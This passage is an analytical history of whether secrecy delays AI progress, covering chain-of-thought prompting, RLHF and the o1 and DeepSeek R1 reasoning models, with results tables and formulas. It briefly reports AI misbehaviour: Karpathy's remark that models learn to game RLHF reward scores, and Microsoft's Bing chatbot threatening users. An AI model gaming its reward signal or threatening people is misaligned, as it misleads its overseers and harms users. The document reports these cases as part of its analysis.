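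That was essentially chain-of-thought prompting already, but the name came in January 2022 from another Google group, Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. One of them, Maarten Bosma, had also worked on the scratchpad paper. In May, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding "Let's think step by step" to the question was often enough, without any worked examples.

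### What the written steps did

The table shows the method on an invented problem. The only difference between the two prompts is in the worked example.

| | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example in the prompt | A shop has 6 boxes of 12 candles and sells 15. How many are left? The answer is 57. | A shop has 6 boxes of 12 candles and sells 15. How many are left? 6 boxes of 12 are 72 candles. 72 − 15 = 57. The answer is 57. |
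| New question | A farmer fills 14 trays of 30 eggs and drops 25 eggs. How many are whole? | The same |
| Typical continuation | The answer is 385. (Wrong) | 14 trays of 30 are 420 eggs. 420 − 25 = 395. The answer is 395. |

Wei and colleagues used eight such examples. These are their results on GSM8K, including those for Google's model PaLM, which they added to the paper a few months after its first version:

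| Model | Parameters | Solved without steps | Solved with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 (2022 version) | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Kojima and colleagues raised the 2022 version of GPT-3's score on GSM8K from 10.4 to 40.7 percent by adding one sentence to the prompt, without giving any worked examples. On MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, the same sentence raised the score from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. Current models solve nearly every problem in both sets.

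The smallest models did slightly worse when they wrote out steps. Their sentences were fluent but didn't follow from one another. Gwern offers a simple explanation. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and one mistake spoils the answer, it solves a problem of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. On a five-step problem, a model that is 99 percent accurate at each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and one that is 90 percent accurate succeeds 59 percent of the time. At 60 percent per step, it succeeds only 8 percent of the time, so writing out the steps hardly helps. A modest improvement in the model can therefore make the technique useful. Gwern puts the threshold at more than 80 billion parameters, which looks a little high, since writing out steps tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

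Kojima and colleagues also ran something close to a controlled test of whether the idea or the model had been missing. They tried different prompts on MultiArith, a set of easy math problems, including the sentence about splitting the problem into steps that Reynolds and McDonell had published in February 2021. With that sentence, the 2022 version of GPT-3 got 72.2 percent of the problems right, not far behind its score with "Let's think step by step". The original GPT-3 from 2020 got only about a fifth right even with the better sentence, up from about 3 percent without it. Most of the improvement between 2020 and 2022 therefore came from the model.

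### Was anyone hiding it?

In 2023, authors at Conjecture, the company with the strict infohazard policy, gave chain-of-thought prompting as an example of a useful delay. They said several sources had told them the idea came from AI Dungeon and had been kept from spreading for a significant time. They also cited a Reddit comment by Gwern. "Kept from spreading" could mean that somebody hid the idea or only that it didn't spread far. The authors didn't name anyone who hid it.

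GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the technique widely, and Gwern featured it on a much-read page about GPT-3. Gwern's own history of the technique doesn't mention secrecy. The 4chan players, kleptid and Robertson all posted in public, and Reynolds and McDonell wrote a paper about it. Some of the people most worried about AI even advertised a closely related idea. In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offered more than a million dollars for adventure stories annotated with the thoughts behind them, to train language models. The institute conceded that this might make models more capable.

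The idea was obscure partly because, as Reynolds and McDonell observed, prompting techniques mostly circulated on blogs and social media among users of GPT-3 and AI Dungeon. Few AI researchers look for results there. The idea also had no agreed name, so a researcher who wondered about it wouldn't have known what to search for, and nobody had measured it on a standard test. Wei and colleagues named it, published test scores for it, and had Google's reputation behind them.

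Laboratories may have known about chain-of-thought prompting and said nothing. That would be closer to secrecy, although a researcher who tries something, finds it mildly helpful and doesn't write it up isn't necessarily guarding it. The general idea had already been published. In 2017 Ling, Yogatama and colleagues trained a network to write out its reasoning before answering algebra problems, and Wei and colleagues credit them as pioneers. Gamers on 4chan seem to have been the first to get steps out of GPT-3 by prompting alone. The journalist Alex Reisner argued in *The Atlantic* in April 2026 that the AI industry is just copying their trick, but the gamers were not the first to have a machine write steps, and reasoning training adds a good deal to what they did.

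Keeping the idea secret probably would not have worked for long. Apart from the one by Reynolds and McDonell, the directory lists at least four papers from 2021 in which researchers had language models write out intermediate steps. If the four groups worked independently, the idea was being rediscovered about four times a year, and somebody who found it in January 2021 and kept quiet would have had it to themselves for three months on average. The four papers are only loosely about the same idea, and some of their authors may have heard of the players, so the true rate could well be lower.

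OpenAI could have kept chain-of-thought prompting secret in July 2020 only if it had already found it. Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that a year and a half after the GPT-3 paper, a model that was already public turned out to be much more capable than anyone had thought. Matuschak concludes that developers may be unable to reliably evaluate a model's capabilities before releasing it. This matters for secrecy because a company that lets outsiders use a model also lets them look for ideas its own staff have missed.

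### The dispute of 2023

The Conjecture authors argued that the gap between chain-of-thought prompting's discovery in a niche community and its becoming public knowledge had "drastically slowed down progress". In their account, the technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon. Once it did, laboratories began training models to write out their steps, which made the models significantly more capable. Better models impressed customers and investors, who put more money into AI. A few years of obscurity would have postponed all of this, and the authors expected the effect to compound.

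A commenter disagreed with nearly every part of this and doubted that AI Dungeon was the source. The commenter wrote that having a model write out its steps is what people try when they want it to do maths. They said that people inside the laboratories had discussed the idea many times, and that it became popular when models became smart enough to use it, around the time of PaLM. They concluded that the delay had almost no effect on timelines and that any effect came from investment. They also asked what training on written steps had achieved so far, given that it was not part of ChatGPT or of the programming models Codex and AlphaCode. Rohin Shah separately asked why the authors believed that the slowdown had been drastic.

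The authors answered that they didn't know how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, and gave PaLM as an example of a model trained on written steps. The example is not quite right, because Google only prompted PaLM for steps when it announced the model in April 2022, and its researchers trained versions on written steps later that year. But that short gap supports the authors' broader claim that laboratories moved quickly once the technique was famous. Gwern writes that by 2023 such training was standard and responsible for large gains. The commenter's question about what it had achieved looks weaker now, since reasoning training later became central to the leading models.

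"A few years" is an exaggeration. OpenAI published its version 15 months after July 2020, and Google published the famous one after 18 months.

How much those 18 months mattered depends on when models that could use the idea became available, which is the date $R$ in the earlier delay formula. A prominent paper could in principle have appeared in July 2020, and most researchers learned of the idea in January 2022. The two models with the largest gains were the improved GPT-3, which OpenAI released in early 2022, and PaLM, which Google announced that April but did not open to outsiders until 2023, so knowing the idea earlier would have brought gains of that size almost no sooner. The original GPT-3 could have used the idea from the start, but in those 18 months its users missed only the ability to get a fifth of some easy arithmetic problems right, which they could already solve with a calculator.

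So the commenter has the stronger argument about prompting. The case for a delay is stronger for training, which doesn't need such a large model. OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter model solved four times as many problems when it learned to write solutions, and models of that size had existed since 2020. If somebody at a large laboratory had taken the AI Dungeon players seriously that July, they could perhaps have collected the written solutions and trained such a model by the end of the year, about ten months before OpenAI published its results. They might also have designed their next large model with written steps in mind. In that case the strong models of 2022 would have come sooner too, and an estimate that assumes they would have arrived on the same date understates the delay.

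This depends on whether the laboratories needed the hint, and there are some signs that they didn't. Anyone working on maths problems could read the 2017 paper. Reynolds and McDonell thank OpenAI, and Miles Brundage, who worked there, for access to GPT-3, so somebody at the company at least knew of their project by early 2021. But a laboratory can know about an idea without giving it staff and a budget, as Google and DeepMind had shown with scaling. OpenAI's researchers may have discussed written steps many times and still treated them as a curiosity until somebody had a dataset to try them on.

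The investment argument seems weaker. GPT-3 was already attracting attention in July 2020 by writing working software, and slow, unreliable arithmetic seems unlikely to have brought in many more investors. The surge in investment followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, ten months after chain-of-thought prompting became famous.

The technique's obscurity probably delayed training models on written reasoning steps by a year at most, if at all, and hardly delayed useful prompting, so "drastically" is much too strong. "Almost no effect" may be correct, but that claim relies on one commenter's account of what people inside the laboratories already knew.

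The answer also depends on who we imagine keeping quiet. If the players had said nothing, OpenAI and Google would probably have published similar papers at about the same time. If Google had withheld the paper by Wei and colleagues, outsiders would still have had the scratchpad paper, with its worked examples in a prompt, and would soon have had better models to try it on. Kojima and colleagues built on Wei and colleagues, so their paper might have come later too. A reasonable guess is that this would have delayed university researchers and smaller companies by a few months, and Google by less. Any danger by then was an attention hazard, since the idea had been public since 2020 and the new information was that it belonged in every serious test of a language model.

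### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be internal messages from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind between July 2020 and October 2021. They would show when researchers first had a model write out its steps, whether they had heard about it from AI Dungeon players, and what they did next. If OpenAI's maths team had the idea before the players did, its obscurity didn't delay OpenAI. If someone at the company forwarded kleptid's tweets and nobody followed them up for a year, people there had seen the idea but didn't believe in it, and a convincing paper in 2020 might have changed their minds.

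An experiment could answer the other half of the question. OpenAI could take the GPT-3 of 2020, if it still has the weights, and train it on worked solutions using only data and methods from that year. Cobbe and colleagues came close to this in 2021, but they tested little besides maths problems. If the model also became better at programming or at answering customers' questions, that would support Conjecture's view, because companies would have paid for those abilities. If it improved only at school arithmetic, even a delay of a full year would have mattered very little to AI developers.

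## Would RLHF have spread as fast without its published papers?

Researchers could easily overlook the gamers who got GPT-3 to write out its steps, but RLHF was much better publicized. OpenAI and DeepMind published it together in 2017, and OpenAI published improved versions over the next five years. Yet the public record shows only three companies training large language models with it before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot. Within a year, Meta and several Chinese developers were using RLHF too. They could have read about it long before, so secrecy would have delayed them only if they needed the papers once they wanted their own chatbot.

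### How RLHF works

Developers usually start with a language model that has learned to answer questions by imitating answers that people wrote. They have it write two answers to the same question and ask a person which is better. Suppose the question is why the sky is blue. The model writes in one answer that air scatters blue light more than red, and in the other that the sky reflects the sea. The person picks the first.

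A second network, the reward model, learns to predict such choices. It gives the answers scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ and turns the difference into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If the reward model initially scores both answers 0, it predicts a 50 percent chance that the person will pick A. If the person picks A, training adjusts the model's parameters to make that choice more probable, which raises A's score and lowers B's. With A at 1.2 and B at −0.8, the difference is 2 and the predicted chance is 88 percent. After tens of thousands of comparisons, the model can also score answers that nobody has rated.

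The last step is reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores as the reward. If developers did only this, the language model would soon find strange answers that the reward model overrates. They therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and train the new one to maximize

$$r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the new model's probability of writing answer $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points, and one that has become a million times as likely loses 1.4.

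The penalty only partly solves the problem. Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it measures what raters tend to like, which may not be what is correct. He added that developers can't run RLHF for very long before the model learns to game the scores. The idea is easy to explain, but using it well requires knowing how many comparisons to collect, how large to make the penalty and when to stop training.

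### Five years of open publication

Researchers had studied learning from comparisons before 2017. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) cites several earlier papers on it, including a formal treatment from 2012. The 2017 paper showed that the method worked with modern neural networks and needed little human effort. People watched pairs of short clips of Atari games or simulated robots and picked the better clip. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. The paper estimates that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

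Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) then proposed a research programme around such reward models in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The method was harder to apply to language than to Atari games. Paul Christiano, who led the early work at OpenAI, had tried it on a small language model in mid-2017, but the results didn't look promising enough to continue.

OpenAI's first paper on RLHF for language models came in September 2019, when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to a version of GPT-2. They collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries, and the model learned mainly to copy whole sentences from the source text. In one run, a coding error flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what raters liked least. Raters had given sexually explicit text very low marks, and by the next morning the model was writing it in response to every prompt. OpenAI published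 an account of the mistake along with the code.

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues got much better summaries. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF over human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. OpenAI again released the comparisons.

In early 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the largest InstructGPT, the reinforcement learning took less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. A company that already had a large language model could therefore easily afford the computing, though it also had to hire raters (OpenAI used about 40) and find engineers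 who could get the method to work.

### Who used it before ChatGPT

| Developer | Early RLHF language model | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | September 2019 |
| DeepMind | GopherCite, then Sparrow | March and September 2022 |
| Anthropic | A research assistant that preceded Claude | April 2022 |
| *OpenAI releases ChatGPT* | | *November 2022* |
| Baidu | Ernie Bot | March 2023 |
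| Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University | ChatGLM | March 2023 |
| Stability AI | StableVicuna | April 2023 |
| Meta | Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 |
| Alibaba | Qwen-Chat | September 2023 |

Some people worked at more than one of the three companies that used RLHF before ChatGPT. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote both the 2017 and 2019 papers. Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, moved to DeepMind in 2019. He led the development of DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, according to *What just happened?*, a retrospective by Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and took over its team in 2021.

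A few outsiders followed the papers before ChatGPT came out. A programmer published a free library in 2020 that reproduced the GPT-2 version, and CarperAI, an offshoot of EleutherAI, was building tools for larger models by October 2022. But no large company without people from the original group seems to have applied RLHF to a language model until ChatGPT succeeded. The five later developers in the table probably got the method from the papers, since none is known to have hired anyone from that group, but ChatGPT gave them a reason to spend money on it.

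DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had needed convincing too. Three of the 2017 paper's authors worked at DeepMind, including Shane Legg, one of its founders, so Hassabis had evidently known about the idea for years. Yet Ngo quotes him as saying of Sparrow, "I thought it wouldn't work because just using RL seemed too easy." He lacked a reason to believe that something so simple would be enough.

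Companies ignored a usable idea for less than the five years between the first paper and ChatGPT, because RLHF, like chain-of-thought prompting, needed a capable model to start from. Irving recalled that OpenAI struggled to get language models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Models good enough for useful summaries existed by 2020, and DeepMind and Google had very large ones by 2021. So even with the papers public, companies with the means to use RLHF waited one or two years.

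### The dispute over ChatGPT

On 25 January 2023 Christiano, who had left OpenAI, defended the early work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Some AI safety researchers thought this work had hastened dangerous AI by making models more profitable. Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could handle many of the obvious problems. He said RLHF would matter more as models improved, but by then it would be increasingly certain that somebody else would have developed it.

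He also rejected leaving the method undiscovered to protect people, calling it "unrealistic and deeply unstable" to hope that nobody would think of it. He argued that researchers needed a working version before they could study its failures or build something better. Delay could also create an overhang, because people would underestimate what models could do and then find out more suddenly.

The main critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed most of its success to RLHF. He argued that others would not soon have done the same, because no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up RLHF in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He didn't count Anthropic because it had so many of the same staff as OpenAI. The gap was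 actually two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. DeepMind's Sparrow weakens it slightly, though the Sparrow team was also led by someone from OpenAI.

Christiano answered that ChatGPT differed from earlier models in more important ways. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to try. People had also failed to notice how much models had improved since GPT-3, so a good demonstration was bound to surprise them. He thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He compared two models OpenAI had offered to programmers: text-davinci-002, trained to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. The difference between them seemed real but modest.

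Other commenters disagreed about that comparison. One had found conversations with the older model unimpressive and noticed on ChatGPT's first day that it was much better. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying. OpenAI might also have changed the underlying data between the two older models, in which case even a careful comparison could not isolate the effect of RLHF.

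The argument about money depended partly on what counted as investment in AI. Habryka guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, including spending inside companies such as Google. He thought the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that products caused half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8 to 20 percent of the variation caused by products, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product so far. Another commenter thought these totals were too high and guessed that the four largest technology companies would together invest closer to $50 billion.

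Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting. It was only 2 to 5 percent of the total. If progress were proportional to spending, an extra 2 to 5 percent for one year would produce one to two and a half weeks of additional progress. Because extra money buys less and less, Christiano expected less than a week from a one-year increase and one to two weeks from a more lasting one. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very powerful AI by one to four weeks.

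Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly toward powerful general AI than most AI spending, and he gave it three to five times the weight. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. By the end, his estimate was four to eight times as long as Christiano's, a much smaller gap than one would expect from how the exchange began.

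Both figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano attributed much less to RLHF, so his figure for it would be days. In a footnote, he guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models, had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The papers would account for even less, because OpenAI could have done the research without publishing it.

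### What happened afterwards

Microsoft's release of a chatbot in its search engine Bing in February 2023 seemed at first to settle part of the dispute. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users and told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that RLHF was the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Ngo also cites Bing as a sign that RLHF was important, and says outright that Microsoft had not used it.

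The case is weaker than it looks. Microsoft has not published how it trained the chatbot. A commenter noted that it repeated itself in ways that even older models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had trained it badly. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Patel in 2024 that OpenAI's own first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs", even though OpenAI had used its full instruction-following method on them, including reinforcement learning. Habryka's description of the chatbot as "economically unviable" was also too strong, because Microsoft kept it online after limiting the length of conversations.

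Schulman thought that outsiders who could fine-tune GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, might have come "pretty close" to matching ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. But he thought one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, and that they would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers, which he said would look "a bit more like RL". If he is right, a substitute existed, but it was more work than Christiano's remark about good dialogues suggests.

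Ngo's other evidence against Christiano is that InstructGPT beat a model more than 100 times its size. The larger model was the original GPT-3, not, as Ngo describes it, one that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on demonstrations, so the result combines the effects of demonstrations and RLHF. The InstructGPT paper does compare the two methods at equal size, and raters preferred the models with RLHF. That supports Ngo's conclusion, though less dramatically.

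Two 2023 papers from Meta suggest that the company could have launched a decent chatbot without RLHF but would still have wanted RLHF for the next version. In May, Zhou, Liu and colleagues reported training a 65-billion-parameter model called LIMA on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, with no preference training. Raters found its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65 percent of the time. In July, the Llama 2 team reported that many of its members had expected to prefer training on human-written answers and had distrusted reinforcement learning as unstable. They changed their minds after trying it, partly because it saved time and money.

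Outsiders also found a simpler way to train on preferences. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimization. They noticed that a model which perfectly maximizes the penalized score above already contains the reward in its own probabilities, since

$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

The constant cancels when this is put into the preference formula, so the chance that a person prefers A depends only on how much more likely each answer has become. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Meta used this method for Llama 3 in 2024. It removes the most difficult part of RLHF but still needs the comparisons. This supports Christiano's view that the reinforcement learning was replaceable, but it doesn't show that human preferences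 could be replaced too.

Preference training is still in general use. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) calls RLHF the standard way to align language models with human preferences. Developers now combine it with other methods, and RLHF Book's 2026 course slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, teach it alongside training on instructions and reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check. AI models also do much of the judging that people once did. Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he didn't expect RLHF to scale to much more capable systems.

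The later use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning may matter more than anything the two sides discussed in 2023. Reasoning training works in much the same way as RLHF, but with a check on the final answer in place of the human preference. Companies that had built the software and hired the people for RLHF already had part of what they needed. Nobody has worked out whether RLHF brought reasoning training forward, but if it did so by even a few months, Christiano's estimate of a few days was too low.

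### How much did the release bring forward?

UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The investment that followed was far larger than $10 billion. According to a comparison Ngo cites, five technology companies now spend more on equipment and buildings than the world invests in oil and gas production. But most of that investment might have come without ChatGPT, so Christiano wanted to ask how many dollars ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

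He expected that GPT-4's release would have drawn people's attention to AI if ChatGPT had not. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have attracted the same attention without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT brought the investment boom forward by about 15 weeks. It brought very powerful AI forward by less, because companies would still have needed time to find chips and staff. However, without ChatGPT's success, OpenAI might have offered GPT-4 only to programmers, as it had done with GPT-3, and the public might have taken longer to notice. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* imagines people discovering language models only in 2025, but it also imagines that nobody had worried about powerful AI beforehand, so it is little help in estimating the effect of one product.

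Other companies might have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. Anthropic had one by the summer of 2022, and Google had been testing its own since at least 2021. Both held back, partly because of the risks. ChatGPT's release made waiting harder to justify, and within four months both companies had opened their chatbots to outsiders. This resembles an attention hazard, because the method was already public and ChatGPT only showed that it was commercially valuable.

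### Did the product need the papers?

One objection is that ChatGPT could draw attention to RLHF only because researchers had already developed it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small changes to the data. ChatGPT also used code from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that searched the internet to answer questions and was trained partly on human preferences. A colleague described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

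But that shows only that OpenAI needed the research, which it would have had even without publishing. Publication could still have helped OpenAI indirectly. The first project was a collaboration with DeepMind, and several people who worked on RLHF wanted to contribute to a public field of AI safety. They might have been less willing to work on a method only one company could use, and then ChatGPT would have come later or been worse.

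The papers probably did more for the companies that adopted RLHF afterwards. Suppose OpenAI had published nothing about RLHF but had still released ChatGPT on the same day. DeepMind and Anthropic would have lost nothing, because their staff already knew the method. Meta and Baidu would have seen that a language model could hold a useful conversation, and they could have trained their own on written dialogues. Google and others had published similar training on instructions in 2021, and the older papers on learning from comparisons would still have been available. Meta's and Baidu's first chatbots would probably have arrived a few months later at most, though it would probably have taken them longer to match how well ChatGPT behaved. Direct preference optimization would probably have come later too, since its inventors started from the published formula.

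Secrecy might have worked better if the whole group had kept the method to itself and released no chatbot. Christiano's argument that others would have done RLHF anyway assumes that those others were independent. Ngo points out that the people most likely to do it were also safety researchers at the leading companies, who justified their own work by saying that someone else would do it. If so, RLHF was less likely to be rediscovered independently in 2020 than its appearance at three companies suggests, and an agreement among a few dozen people might have delayed it by a year or more. But they would have had to agree before 2017, when most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical.

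## What happens when a result is announced and the method withheld?

OpenAI published its work on RLHF for five years before it had a chatbot to sell. When it next made a big change in training, it released the product but withheld most of the method. Google withheld the method behind an attack on encryption in March 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI did the same with another discovery that December. In all three cases, outsiders learned that something was possible and had to work out the rest, so the cases test how much that knowledge alone helps.

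### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On AIME, a hard American maths competition for school students, the full o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the first try. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model until then, solved 12 percent.

OpenAI explained in general terms how it had done this. It had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to think productively, and the model had learned to notice its mistakes, break problems into steps and try something else when stuck. Two graphs showed accuracy rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, though OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. It also published a handful of complete chains of thought, each a continuous text full of doubts and second attempts.

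OpenAI disclosed the result and most of the idea, but withheld the weights, the training problems, the algorithm, the way it scored answers and the amount of compute. It showed users only a summary of the model's written reasoning, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

Part of the idea had already leaked. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry. A source compared it to STaR, a method that researchers at Stanford and Google had published in 2022, two years before o1. In STaR, which is very nearly reasoning training, a model writes out its reasoning for many problems, and the researchers keep the chains that end in the right answer, train the model on them, and repeat the process.

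Rivals soon had reasoning models of their own:

| Developer | Model | Announced | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 2024 | 10 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 11 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | 19 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | 19 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 24 |

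R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the biggest impression. It scored 79.8 percent on AIME, about the same as o1, and DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on how it trained the model.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. To make an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave the model maths and programming problems and rewarded it for correct final answers, which a program could check, and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. The reinforcement learning used no worked examples of good reasoning.

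For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer a weight of 1.73, which makes it more likely, and each wrong answer a weight of −0.58, which makes it less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard. DeepSeek calls this method group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It doesn't need the second network that reinforcement learning often uses to estimate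 how well an answer is going.

R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. During training, its chains of thought grew longer without anyone asking for that, and it began rechecking its own work. But its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore trained first on a few thousand readable examples and then ran the reinforcement learning. Next it had the model write about 600,000 good solutions and trained V3-Base on those and 200,000 other examples. It finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded answers people would like.

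The paper also reported that DeepSeek had tried scoring every step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps, and could not get either to work well. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one of these methods, and a team at Alibaba had built a model around tree search in November 2024. OpenAI's hint was vague enough that other developers could spend a lot on the wrong method, and DeepSeek's paper helped others avoid doing so.

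DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3-Base into R1 at $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for V3's training run. But within a week of R1's release, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues had reproduced R1-Zero's behaviour in a small demonstration called TinyZero, which cost less than $30. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. That model and one with 1.5 billion parameters learned to try combinations and check them, but one with 0.5 billion only guessed.

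For the s1 project, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere instead collected 1,000 questions with chains of thought written by Google's Gemini and trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which rent for around $20. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning too early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. It solved 57 percent of the AIME problems, more than o1-preview had.

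Both projects began with Alibaba's Qwen models, which had cost far more to train. Those models may also have been unusually easy to improve. Another group used reinforcement learning on a single example to raise a small Qwen model's score on a set of maths problems from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, and researchers later found that some Qwen models improve even when the rewards are random. Much of the ability was evidently in the models already, so reasoning training, like chain-of-thought prompting before it, drew partly on an overhang.

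### Hint, earlier papers or copying?

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately for R1's reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained text generated by OpenAI's models. That text may have made V3 a better starting point, but it can hardly explain how DeepSeek found the method, because OpenAI had hidden o1's chains of thought and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without examples of reasoning. TinyZero's success also shows that the method works for people who have no access to o1's chains.

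Copying explains the next stage much better. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's solutions, and it scored 72.6 percent on AIME. A model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning scored only 47.0 percent. So once anyone sells or gives away a model whose reasoning is visible, others can train on its solutions instead of doing the reinforcement learning themselves. Google had shown users Gemini's full chains of thought, which made s1 possible, but replaced them with summaries in May 2025.

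Earlier publications also explain a good deal. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists papers from before o1 on training models to reason, including STaR, Quiet-STaR (2024), and a 2022 paper comparing rewards for final answers with rewards for individual steps. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, and used it to raise a small model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. A DeepMind paper on teaching models to correct themselves by reinforcement learning appeared one week after o1, too soon to be a response.

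But if the papers had been enough, somebody besides OpenAI should have had a reasoning model by September 2024. One reason nobody did is that good enough base models were new. Another is probably that a gain of five percentage points doesn't persuade a company to change its plans, while a jump from 12 to 74 percent does. DeepSeek's paper credits OpenAI with being first to improve models by lengthening their chains of thought. Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's heads of research, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Both can be true, since DeepSeek could have learned from OpenAI that the approach was worth a large effort and then worked out the method itself.

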